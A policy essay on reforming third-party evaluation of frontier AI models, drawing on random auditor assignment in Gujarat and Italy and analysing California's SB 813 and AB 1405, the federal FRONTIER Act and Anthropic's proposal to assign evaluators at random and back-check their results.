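Random assignment has lasted. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), a notice from a compliance firm, shows that the board still planned to allot auditors at random for the year from April 2020. It is much less clear whether the auditors stayed truthful. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 review by India's Comptroller and Auditor General, examined audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. It found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or, where plants had them, from continuous monitors. The public could not see the audit reports.

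This is discouraging, but it does not show that the original effect disappeared. The 26 plants included power stations and refineries, while the plants in the trial were smaller and mostly in textiles. The CAG chapter also does not give the size or direction of the mismatches. Neither that review nor 3ie's repeated the comparison between audits and independent back-checks. When the board gave up back-checks, it lost its best means of finding out whether the reform was still working.

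Regulators in two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. In 2025 India issued national audit rules. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules provide for random selection of auditors. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may still hire auditors to check their own compliance, and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

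### Which conditions hold for AI

The Gujarat auditors measured concentrations in standard units and compared them with legal limits, such as 150 milligrams per cubic metre for particulates, so the researchers could define a false report exactly. The danger posed by an AI model has no standard unit, and an honest evaluator could have defended any of METR's very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also set many of the limits themselves, such as whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. AI evaluations therefore mostly lack a clear test for a false report, but some questions come closer to having one. For example, a second team can check how often a safeguard blocks a fixed set of attacks, or whether a company monitors its AI agents as it claims to.

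Gujarat also had dozens of qualified audit firms, and more volunteered than the trial could use. Frontier AI has only a few evaluators that can do the most demanding work. A public body could still assign them at random, but the threat of excluding an inaccurate one would be less believable if nobody could replace it. Duflo and colleagues point out that having few auditors may help, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. They add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

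The number of similar plants matters mainly for testing whether a reform works. About nine in ten plants in the trial were textile plants, and with hundreds of them, chance differences largely averaged out. Nobody could run the same trial on a handful of AI developers whose models and safety practices differ. Researchers could instead randomise something smaller, such as which results in a system card a second team repeats. This could show whether evaluators tend to soften results, but not how developers respond to stricter evaluators. The differences between developers also make it harder to switch evaluators, since each new one has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complex audits, such as those of company accounts.

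Repeating a measurement was cheap in Gujarat. The researchers tentatively estimated that the whole reform, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, cost about $1,300 per plant. Repetition can be cheap in AI too, when the test is automated and the second team has access. It is easier in one respect, because a saved checkpoint does not change between tests the way a factory's emissions change between visits. But a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs new participants each time, and weeks of expert attempts to defeat a safeguard are expensive to repeat.

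The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. It had cut off power or water to nearly 10% of the plants at least once in the year before the trial. AI developers generally make their own release decisions, so better evaluation reports might inform the public without changing what developers do.

The misconduct in Gujarat was also much cruder than anything known about leading AI evaluators, since many auditors there appear to have made up numbers. An AI evaluator is more likely to soften a report by choosing easier tests or gentler wording, and the trial offers little evidence about that. Similar reforms in AI shouldn't be expected to bring an 80% improvement, because there may be less false reporting to remove. The trial does give good reason to doubt that licensing and professional pride are enough when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

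### What an AI back-check would involve

In an AI back-check, a second team could start by rescoring a random sample of the model's transcripts from the evaluator's records, without seeing the first scores. This step takes the least work, and it would expose disputable choices such as how to count cheating. The team would then rerun a sample of the tests on the same checkpoint, with the same instructions, tools and computing budget. A model can answer differently each time, so both teams would need several runs to know how much their results could differ by chance. Finally, the second team would try some tasks of its own to find out whether the first evaluator had chosen unusually easy ones. To check claims about a company's practices, it would need to inspect logs or interview staff again.

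A modest sample can be a real deterrent. Suppose that an evaluator reports 50 results and softens five of them, and that a second team repeats ten at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one softened result is:

**1 − (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 0.69**

If the evaluator softened only one result, the chance that it would be in the sample would be 0.2. Even then, the back-check would catch it only if the difference were larger than chance variation. Back-checks would therefore work better against widespread softening than against one careful omission, and they would work poorly against a summary that describes accurate results too favorably.

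The engineering colleges could visit a factory without warning, but a team testing an unreleased model needs the developer to give it access. The developer could grant the second team access at the start of every evaluation, before anyone draws the sample of results to check. The developer and the first evaluator would know that a back-check was coming, but not which results it would cover. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the second team, or that team would face the same pressure as the first.

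## Licensing evaluators while developers still choose and pay them

Gujarat licensed its pollution auditors but let the plants choose and pay them. American legislators have mostly favoured the same combination for AI evaluators. They call a publicly licensed or officially designated evaluator an independent verification organisation (IVO). California passed a voluntary IVO law in September 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. A licence can exclude evaluators who lack expertise or have close ties to the industry. But if a developer still chooses and pays its evaluator, all the licensed evaluators have a reason to want that developer's approval.

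### Fathom's model

The best-known advocate of IVOs is Fathom, which has worked on the approach for two years and sponsored California's law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets outcome standards for safety, licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn public trust and a clearer legal position. An outcome standard specifies how safe a system has to be, and the verifier works out how to measure it.

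Fathom wants IVOs to test models with their own tools, not just check that a company does what it claims. It would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. For ordinary harms to people and property, it would keep verification voluntary and rely on customers, insurers and the courts to reward companies that take part.

The model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. The developer no longer decides how safe is safe enough or who is qualified to judge, but the model leaves open who hires the tester. Fathom criticises OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI, under which developers would hire their own auditor, CAISI would set only the audit methods, and the government could advise but not block a release. Fathom prefers the draft federal bill of June 2026 because it would license the evaluators.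 But the two proposals differ less than Fathom suggests, because developers would also hire their own IVO under the draft, though only from an approved list.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how evaluators apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them, and when they lose that status. Developers do not have to use an IVO. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the bill as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a statement from his office.

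An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", but whether and how much it is paid can't depend on the results. The market-rate condition is useful because a fee far above that rate could be a disguised reward. Even with both conditions, the IVO still has a financial interest in being hired again.

The agency must also consider whether an applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company under assessment. That phrase omits financial dependence, although another criterion is whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement. Anthropic's published criteria for choosing its own evaluators are stricter, since they rule out financial dependence on the company. The law's criteria are only a minimum, so the agency could add to them, for example by capping the share of an IVO's income that comes from any one developer.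 It probably could not ban developers' fees, because the law expressly allows them.

SB 813 also lost much of Fathom's model in the legislature. A June draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses, would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards in two tiers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and does not require the agency to set the safety outcomes that evaluators are meant to verify. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers existing standards when it decides who qualifies.

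A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the register must open by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The rule probably covers audits of whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish, but not tests of a model's abilities like those METR runs.

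Registration requires less than licensing does. Auditors describe their qualifications and procedures, and the agency publishes these descriptions with a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor. The agency can remove an auditor for breaking the rules, and members of the public can report misconduct. The law treats reasonable pay from the audited company as acceptable in itself. It does not mention contingent fees, though these would probably count as an interest that impairs the auditor's independence. Auditors' registration fees go into a state fund that pays only for running the register.

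AB 1405 is stricter about staff. An auditor may not review its own work, and it may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, so an auditor can now apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

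These laws may matter most as preparation for mandatory audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told the trade publication CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits. OpenAI called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January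 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two duties. The first applies to a "large" developer, one with revenues above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Every year it would have to hire a third party to audit whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor would not need a licence. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

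The second duty applies only to a "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. This matters more than checking compliance, because a company can follow a weak safety policy perfectly. Yet the bill expressly bars contingent fees only for the compliance auditor. It leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write. The Under Secretary would very likely ban contingent fees, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by extending the bill's ban to IVOs.

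To get a licence, an applicant would have to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications. It would also have to report its sources of funding and revenue to the government. The bill does not explain how an IVO that earns all its income from AI developers could be independent of their industry. The regulations might require other income or treat ordinary fees as harmless, as California does. A strict reading of independence could exclude most qualified specialists. It could also delay the scheme, because the duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity for a client.

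An IVO would have broad discretion. The bill treats a model's risks as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Two honest evaluators could agree about what a model can do and still disagree about whether its benefits outweigh that risk.

The bill would not pool developers' payments or have anyone else assign the evaluator. Developers would pay registration fees to the Department of Commerce, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The bill also does not limit developers' freedom to replace their IVOs, so a developer that disliked a report could retain another licensed IVO without giving a reason. By contrast, American listed companies must announce a change of financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one.

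The table compares California's designated IVOs with the bill's licensed ones.

| Channel of influence | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer chooses, and may choose nobody | Developer must choose a licensed IVO |
| Fees | Developer may pay market rates | Developer retains the IVO; no rule on rates |
| Contingent fees | Barred | Left to regulations |
| Renewal value | Unchanged | No limit on replacing the IVO |
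| Free usage and credits | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Shares and future jobs | Left to the agency's criteria | Left to regulations, with self-audits of staff |
| Access | No right of access | Right to see records, staff and systems |
| Control of the report | No specific rule | Government receives it when the developer does |

The provisions in the last two rows are the bill's best protection for a critical evaluator. A developer could not suppress an assessment the government already had, and any IVO it hired would have a legal right to the evidence. But the developer could still hire a more lenient IVO next time.

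### How much the threat of losing a licence can do

A licence raises the penalty for an evaluator's misconduct, because the evaluator can lose every client at once. The FRONTIER Act uses this threat intelligently by protecting an IVO that gives an honest warning. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.

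The model of incentives used earlier shows when this threat is enough. An evaluator gains by softening a report if D × V, its expected loss of future work from a harsh one, is greater than p × R, its expected loss from exposure. Suppose that an IVO has n clients, each with the same renewal value V. Losing its licence then costs it at most n × V. Let r be the chance that the regulator revokes the licence once someone has exposed a soft report. If the IVO has nothing else to lose, the licence can remove the incentive only when:

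**p × r × n > D**

Whether the threat of revocation works depends on how many clients the IVO has. Higher fees make no difference, because they raise the value of its licence and its next contract in the same proportion. With the earlier invented figures, a fall of 0.4 in the chance of renewal (D) and a 0.1 chance of exposure (p), an IVO would need at least five clients for the threat to work if the regulator always revoked licences after exposure, and at least nine if it did so half the time. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the bill, says that it covers only a "handful" of companies, so few IVOs could have nine clients.

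An IVO would have other things to lose, including its reputation and any unlicensed work, so it would be more cautious than this calculation suggests. But revocation may also be unlikely. If only two or three IVOs are licensed, revoking one licence could leave a developer without a lawful evaluator.

Competition between IVOs has a similar drawback. Having many licensed evaluators makes it easier for the regulator to remove a bad one, but also easier for a developer to replace a strict one, which raises D. The power of an IVO's findings could also raise D. Under the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. A developer has much more to fear from that evaluator than from one that can only publish criticism. Fathom itself says that a competitive market suits voluntary verification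 better than compulsory verification.

### An auditor of auditors

One remedy is an "auditor of auditors", a body that inspects evaluators' work and can discipline them. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this for financial auditing. In the model, such a body raises p, the chance of exposure, but leaves developers free to hire whom they like.

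The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order, at any time, an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. This power could do some of the work of a separate inspectorate, which the bill would not create. The order could go to the developer, which would have to obtain the assessment, or to a licensed IVO, which would have to prepare a report. The bill does not specify whether that IVO must be the one that did the original work. The power would work as a back-check only if the Under Secretary could choose a different IVO, rather than leaving the choice to the developer.

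The bill also does not require the Under Secretary to use this power regularly or at random. IVOs would know they might be checked, but not how likely a check was. Requiring a second IVO to repeat a random share of every assessment would be a much better deterrent, and would need only a small change to the bill.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would report each year on how many IVOs held licences, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry. It could also recommend changes to the law. Its reports would help Congress notice if one or two developers supplied most of an IVO's income, but they would not reveal whether any particular IVO evaluation was too lenient.

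### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from all claims for losses arising from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed, except a federal lawsuit over death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill's definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that protects the makers of emergency medicines and vaccines. Anyone suing would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand documents from the IVO until a court had ruled on any early motion to dismiss.

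Victims therefore could not sue an IVO that carelessly skipped an important test. Even if an IVO had deliberately misled the government, a business that lost $1 billion of property could not sue it. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its civil penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to developers. The main sanction against a dishonest IVO would be the loss of its licence.

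There are good reasons to give evaluators some protection from liability. An evaluator that earns a few million dollars a year could not pay for a disaster that caused billions of dollars in damage, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. Without a limit on liability, non-profits and small specialist groups might refuse the work and leave it to large firms that know less about AI. Very large claims also add little deterrence for a small organisation, because a $50 million claim would already bankrupt it.

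These arguments, though, support a cap on damages more than near-total immunity. Congress could let victims sue over gross negligence up to an amount that insurers would cover. The insurer would then have a financial reason to check that the IVO worked carefully. Under the bill as drafted, nobody outside the government would have that financial interest in the quality of an assessment.

### What other states have done

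Some state proposals would protect developers from lawsuits instead. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), introduced in March, would have courts presume that a company was not liable for an injury if a licensed IVO had verified its system against the risk that caused the injury. The injured person could still try to prove otherwise. This would give companies a reason to volunteer for verification, but it would also make a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

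Minnesota's bill is meant to offset this by holding the IVO responsible for harm. The state would have to revoke the IVO's licence if a system it verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the state could first give it a chance to fix the problem. This threat is stronger than the federal one but cruder, because it has no exception for an IVO that warned the developer. A careful IVO could lose its licence through bad luck, and one that feared this might refuse to verify the riskiest systems, which most need scrutiny.

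Other states have done less. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of whether an IVO framework is feasible and whether the state should license the evaluators, with a report due by 1 November 2026. Fathom reports that in May Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which the state sets safety outcomes and independent experts check whether products meet them.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its SB 315, according to the California committee's analysis, requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. The auditor must disclose how it manages conflicts of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the measure. Developers choose the auditor here too, so the requirement does not make the auditor any less dependent on its client.

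The FRONTIER Act would probably displace the Illinois duty, because it would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on developers over third-party auditing of catastrophic risks. California's SB 813 has a better chance of surviving, because it imposes no duty on developers. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because companies could face conflicting rules from California, Connecticut and Ohio, where legislators have proposed their own IVO scheme. A single federal system would prevent such conflicts, but it would also stop states from trying stricter rules on who chooses and pays evaluators.

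### Speed, competition and public cost

Supporters of licensing argue that private evaluators can keep up with AI better than legislators can. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made this argument for the June version of SB 813, warning that technical requirements in a statute could be out of date before they took effect. Minnesota's bill would address this problem by letting a licensed IVO change its tests as soon as it notified the state, which would then have six months to object. This advantage does not depend on the developer choosing the evaluator, because an IVO assigned by a public body could update its methods just as quickly.

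The argument from competition is more mixed. Several IVOs with different methods are more likely to notice a danger than a single approved tester, and new evaluators have a reason to enter a market with paying clients. But evaluators compete to offer whatever the buyer wants, which in Gujarat was often a low price. A licensing body can set minimum requirements for each assessment, and the FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to do so. Above that minimum, the developer decides what counts as good service, and some developers may shop around for a favorable evaluator.

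The clearest advantage is low public cost, because the developer pays for the evaluation and the state needs only an office to issue and supervise licences. Even that office need not cost taxpayers much. Minnesota, for example, would charge IVOs enough to cover its administrative costs. Elected officials who would never find the money for a large public testing programme might therefore accept licensing. But the cheapest version, an office that reads applications and waits for complaints, is also the least able to check the evaluators' work, since rerunning a difficult safety test requires expensive staff and computing power.

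Licensing also helps to create the profession that a compulsory system would need. California legislators have repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits, then removed the requirement or failed to pass it. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", with few standards for audits or auditors. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was not a lack of interest but the absence of a framework for deciding who could do them. This seems fair, although business groups that dislike audits also have a reason to insist that auditors be perfect before audits become compulsory.

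Licensing would probably not be enough, because state-licensed auditors in Gujarat still misreported widely. AI evaluators may be more scrupulous, and the FRONTIER Act would give the government more information than Gujarat's regulator had. But a licensing office mostly sees an evaluator's qualifications, methods and declared interests, and cannot easily tell whether the evaluator would have written a harsher report for a different client.

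In June 2026, Anthropic recommended in its policy proposals exploring a licensing system for evaluators together with government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. Congress could add such funding to the FRONTIER Act and keep the Act's licences. A public body that assigned evaluators to developers would still need a list of competent ones, which a licensing system would supply.

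## Assigning evaluators to developers

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to hire a licensed evaluator, but could pick any of them. Assignment removes that choice. Someone other than the developer, usually a public body, matches each developer with an evaluator, at random or by rule. This can work in several ways:

- In a random draw, the public body picks a name by lot from the eligible evaluators, as Gujarat does with its pollution auditors.
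- In a rota, evaluators take turns in a fixed order. A rota is hard to rig, but the developer knows years ahead who is coming and has time to court that evaluator with consulting work or free usage.
- Under selection by a regulator, an official chooses the evaluator who seems to fit the job best. This makes good use of scarce skills, but it gives the official the power over evaluators' income that the developer used to have.
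- With a shortlist and a veto, the public body offers several names, and the developer picks one or strikes out those it dislikes.

### Evaluator shopping

The main reason to assign evaluators is to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. A developer can shop without offering a bribe, by reading evaluators' old reports, inviting proposals, and asking each evaluator how it would score a model that cheats on a test.

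Suppose that there are five licensed evaluators, and that each has a 20% chance of being lenient. A developer that sounds out all five finds at least one lenient evaluator with probability:

**1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67**

A random draw gives it a lenient evaluator only 20% of the time. Arrangements that leave the developer some choice fall in between:

| Rule | Chance of a lenient evaluator |
|---|---|
| Random draw, no refusals | 20% |
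| Random draw, one refusal without a reason | 36% |
| Developer picks from three names drawn at random | 49% |
| Developer sounds out all five | 67% |

These figures assume that one evaluator's leniency is independent of another's. But evaluators share methods, funders and former colleagues, so they may well be lenient about the same things. If the five were always either all lenient or all strict, shopping around wouldn't help the developer, and the chance of getting a lenient evaluator would be 20% under every rule. If exactly one of the five were lenient, a developer that looked hard enough would always find it.

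With ten evaluators, the developer's chance of finding a lenient one rises to 89%, while a random draw still gives a 20% chance. The example also treats leniency as fixed, but evaluators could become more lenient to win work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence of this from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones, which leads inspectors to compete by being more lenient. Owners are also less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car.

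Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms as a protection against developers shopping for favourable evaluators. If every contract guaranteed the same access and reporting duties, a developer could not look for an evaluator willing to accept less, though it could still look for one that judges more leniently.

### A random draw for Italian town auditors

A reform in Italy isolated the effect of assignment better than the Gujarat trial did. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review their budgets. Mayors in effect chose these auditors until August 2011, when the national government replaced that system with a random draw during the European debt crisis. National rules already kept auditors' fees within a narrow range, and the reform did not change those rules.

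*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) describes the procedure for assigning auditors to towns. A local office of the Interior Ministry draws three names by computer for each auditor post. The town must appoint the first, and may move to the second only if the first refuses or has a conflict of interest. Recent councillors, local officials and anyone who already holds eight such posts are ineligible. Towns with more than 15,000 people get auditors with at least ten years' standing and two earlier municipal appointments. Auditors serve three-year terms. About 20% of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, mostly where it was far from home, but fewer than 3% of towns needed a new draw.

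The old auditors' terms expired at different times, for reasons outside the mayors' control, so Vannutelli could compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not. The share of auditors reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, largely by collecting more property tax. The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. This fits the model of renewal value, though Vannutelli calls the evidence suggestive.

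The study measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of auditors' reports. The reform also brought in many new auditors, who account for part of the effect. It is still good evidence that who appoints the auditor matters when fees stay the same.

The biggest difference from frontier AI is the number of auditors. Almost 14,000 new auditors joined the Italian list, making up about 60% of it. Vannutelli presents random assignment with compulsory rotation as effective when the pool of auditors is large, and notes that American rotation rules after Enron achieved little because a few firms dominate the market. The Italian reform also met political resistance, and in 2019 the large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

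### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies that would be evaluated, proposed randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) makes recommendations, mainly to the US federal government, on four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

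These developers would publish a report on their models' risks every six months. They would also have to regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's main claims.

By default, the developer would still choose its evaluator, but Anthropic warns of evaluator shopping. As a remedy, it suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases". Anthropic offers this as an option, not a firm recommendation, and left it out of its shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

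Anthropic also describes a weaker protection that doesn't require assigning evaluators. An agency could penalise a developer, or stop it from deploying more models, if its evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough, or had too little time or access. This would deter the worst evaluator shopping, but an agency would struggle to prove that a developer had chosen a competent evaluator for its leniency.

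Anthropic has mixed interests in the outcome. It would give up its current freedom to choose its evaluators, which makes the proposal more credible. But a rule that bound every developer might burden Anthropic less than its rivals, since it already works with METR, which has criticised it in public. The proposal should be judged on its merits, and two details need work.

If "high-stakes" meant a high score on the developer's own tests, the developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly to avoid the random draw. A trigger based on the developer's size or spending on training would be harder to manipulate. The agency should rate evaluators on their unredacted reports. An evaluator's public reasoning looks less rigorous when the evidence for it has been redacted, so a developer could otherwise use redactions to lower the rating of an evaluator it disliked.

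### Earlier proposals

Several years earlier, in a 2022 academic paper, Raji and colleagues had argued that a regulator or an accreditation body, rather than the developer, should choose the auditors of AI systems, or that a central fund should pay them. They also proposed an oversight board that could require auditors to rotate. Such arrangements would be unusual among the American audit schemes they surveyed. In all six third-party schemes that used private auditors, the audited company selected and paid them. In four other schemes, the regulator selected the auditors, who were public employees.

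*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine high-risk audit regimes and suggested appointing audit firms from a pool according to their expertise, while reserving the most sensitive model tests for public bodies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes giving early access to a group of auditors who have diverse interests and were not selected by the developer. Using a group makes the choice of any one evaluator less important, but it occupies several scarce teams with one model.

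A forum post, *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, proposes that a single organisation, or one for each specialism, run the evaluations that developers report at release. Developers would submit their models at least a week before release. They could not shop for a lenient evaluator, but a mistake or bias in that one organisation would affect every developer's results.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would change evaluators' incentives without assigning them to developers. Its reasoning is that an insurer that must pay for a disaster has its own reason to want an accurate risk assessment.

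### A procedure for frontier AI

A workable scheme could combine the Italian draw with these proposals:

1. A public agency lists every evaluator that meets a published standard, and publishes its reasons for refusing any applicant.
2. Evaluators declare payments, shareholdings and recent jobs, and the agency excludes them from developers with which they have a conflict. While on the list, they take no other paid work from any developer in the scheme.
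3. The agency divides the assessment by specialism, for example into biology, cybersecurity and the developer's internal controls.
4. Software draws three names in order for each part, and the first one available does the work. The developer may object only for a stated reason, and the agency decides whether the reason is good enough.
5. The evaluator serves for two years and covers all the developer's models in that time. The developer cannot dismiss it, and it cannot serve the same developer in the next term.
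6. A team from outside the draw repeats a random sample of the results.

The length of an evaluator's term is a compromise, because evaluators who stay longer learn more about a company but may also grow fond of it. Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. The evidence that rotation helps is mixed. One study of financial auditing found few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a change, possibly because the new partners noticed old errors. A two-year term would give an evaluator time to learn a developer's systems but would end before the relationship became too comfortable.

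### Three developers and six evaluators

With so few organisations in the field, the draw can quickly stop being random. Suppose developers A, B and C each need an evaluator with expertise in biology, and each evaluator has enough staff for only one developer at a time.

| Evaluator | Meets the standard | Biology expertise | Conflict with | Can assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | A | B, C |
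| 2 | Yes | Yes | B | A, C |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | C | A, B |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | A, B, C | None |
| 5 | Yes | No | None | None |
| 6 | No | Yes | None | None |

With no restrictions, there would be 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to match the three developers with different evaluators. Excluding evaluator 6 for poor quality leaves 60, and excluding evaluator 5 for lack of expertise leaves 24. Excluding matches with conflicts of interest leaves two. Either A gets evaluator 2, B gets 3 and C gets 1, or A gets 3, B gets 1 and C gets 2.

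In the next term, the ban on returning to the same developer leaves only the unused match. If the ban lasts one term, the two matches alternate and the draw becomes a fixed rotation. If it lasts two terms, no match is possible in the third term.

A developer could also exploit such a small pool. If A wanted evaluator 3, it could give evaluator 2 a small consulting contract, creating a conflict of interest that left only the second match. A would then have chosen its own evaluator and those of both its competitors. Evaluators on the list should therefore not take other work from developers.

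Back-checks would have a similar problem if the three usable evaluators checked one another's work, because each would have a reason to be lenient with the others. Government institutes or university teams that took no part in the draw would be better suited to the job, as Gujarat's engineering colleges were.

One way to enlarge the pool is to let each evaluator take two developers at once, which would give the first draw eight possible outcomes instead of two. Another is to divide the work by specialism, so that evaluator 5 could do the cybersecurity tests. In the Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*, the policy writer Dean Ball imagines separate licensed bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and the automation of AI research, though he does not propose to assign them. Brundage and colleagues would have a lead auditor coordinate specialist subcontractors and take responsibility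 for the whole audit. The agency would then need to approve the subcontractors too, because a conflicted evaluator could otherwise return as one.

A random draw has some value even when only one evaluator is eligible, because the developer still cannot drop a critic. But the developer then knows who its next evaluator will be, which removes some of the protection against courting that evaluator in advance.

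### Familiarity, skills and time

Developers can reasonably object that evaluators they don't know will do worse work. In *Send Them In*, the commentator Leicht argues that the US government should send outside evaluators into AI companies, partly because the existing evaluators have a rapport with the companies' safety teams. He predicts that if government security staff joined an internal chat channel instead, it would go quiet. An unfamiliar evaluator might likewise get correct answers to its questions but miss the remarks that would have led it to ask better questions.

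The Italian results suggest that familiarity can do more harm than good, since the gains came mainly from towns whose new auditor lived at least an hour away. But losing familiarity would probably matter more in AI, because developers' internal systems don't follow a common format as municipal accounts do. Leicht expects evaluators to become more willing to challenge developers once the government requires their presence, and suggests rotating evaluators to reduce the remaining social pressure.

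A stronger objection to a pure draw is that the evaluator drawn may lack the right skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) favours letting developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, given the model and the assessor's qualifications. Developers know their models best, but they can tell the agency what skills an assessment needs without naming who should do it. Drawing only from evaluators with those skills avoids the worst mismatches but shrinks the pool. Vannutelli also reported larger gains from auditors with more expertise, so the agency should not admit weak evaluators just to make the draw look more random.

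New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. If this takes two months, it uses about 8% of a two-year term. But if the agency held a new draw for every model and the developer released one every two months, no evaluator would finish learning before its term ended. The agency should therefore assign evaluators to companies rather than to individual models, and hold the draw well before the old term ends. Italian towns must give notice at least two months ahead. An urgent investigation should normally go to the current evaluator, since a new team might spend most of a six-day visit learning how the company works. None of these measures help if the field has too few qualified people.

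### A regulator with favourites

An agency that rates evaluators can also favor those that reach the conclusions it wants. Under assignment, evaluators depend on the agency for work instead of on the developer. Officials might give a low rating to an evaluator that embarrassed a company the government wanted to promote, or to one that found nothing wrong with a company the government disliked.

This danger is plausible in the United States. Ball wrote in mid-2026 that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over frontier models. If such an agency ran the ratings, evaluators would have good reason to worry about its politics.

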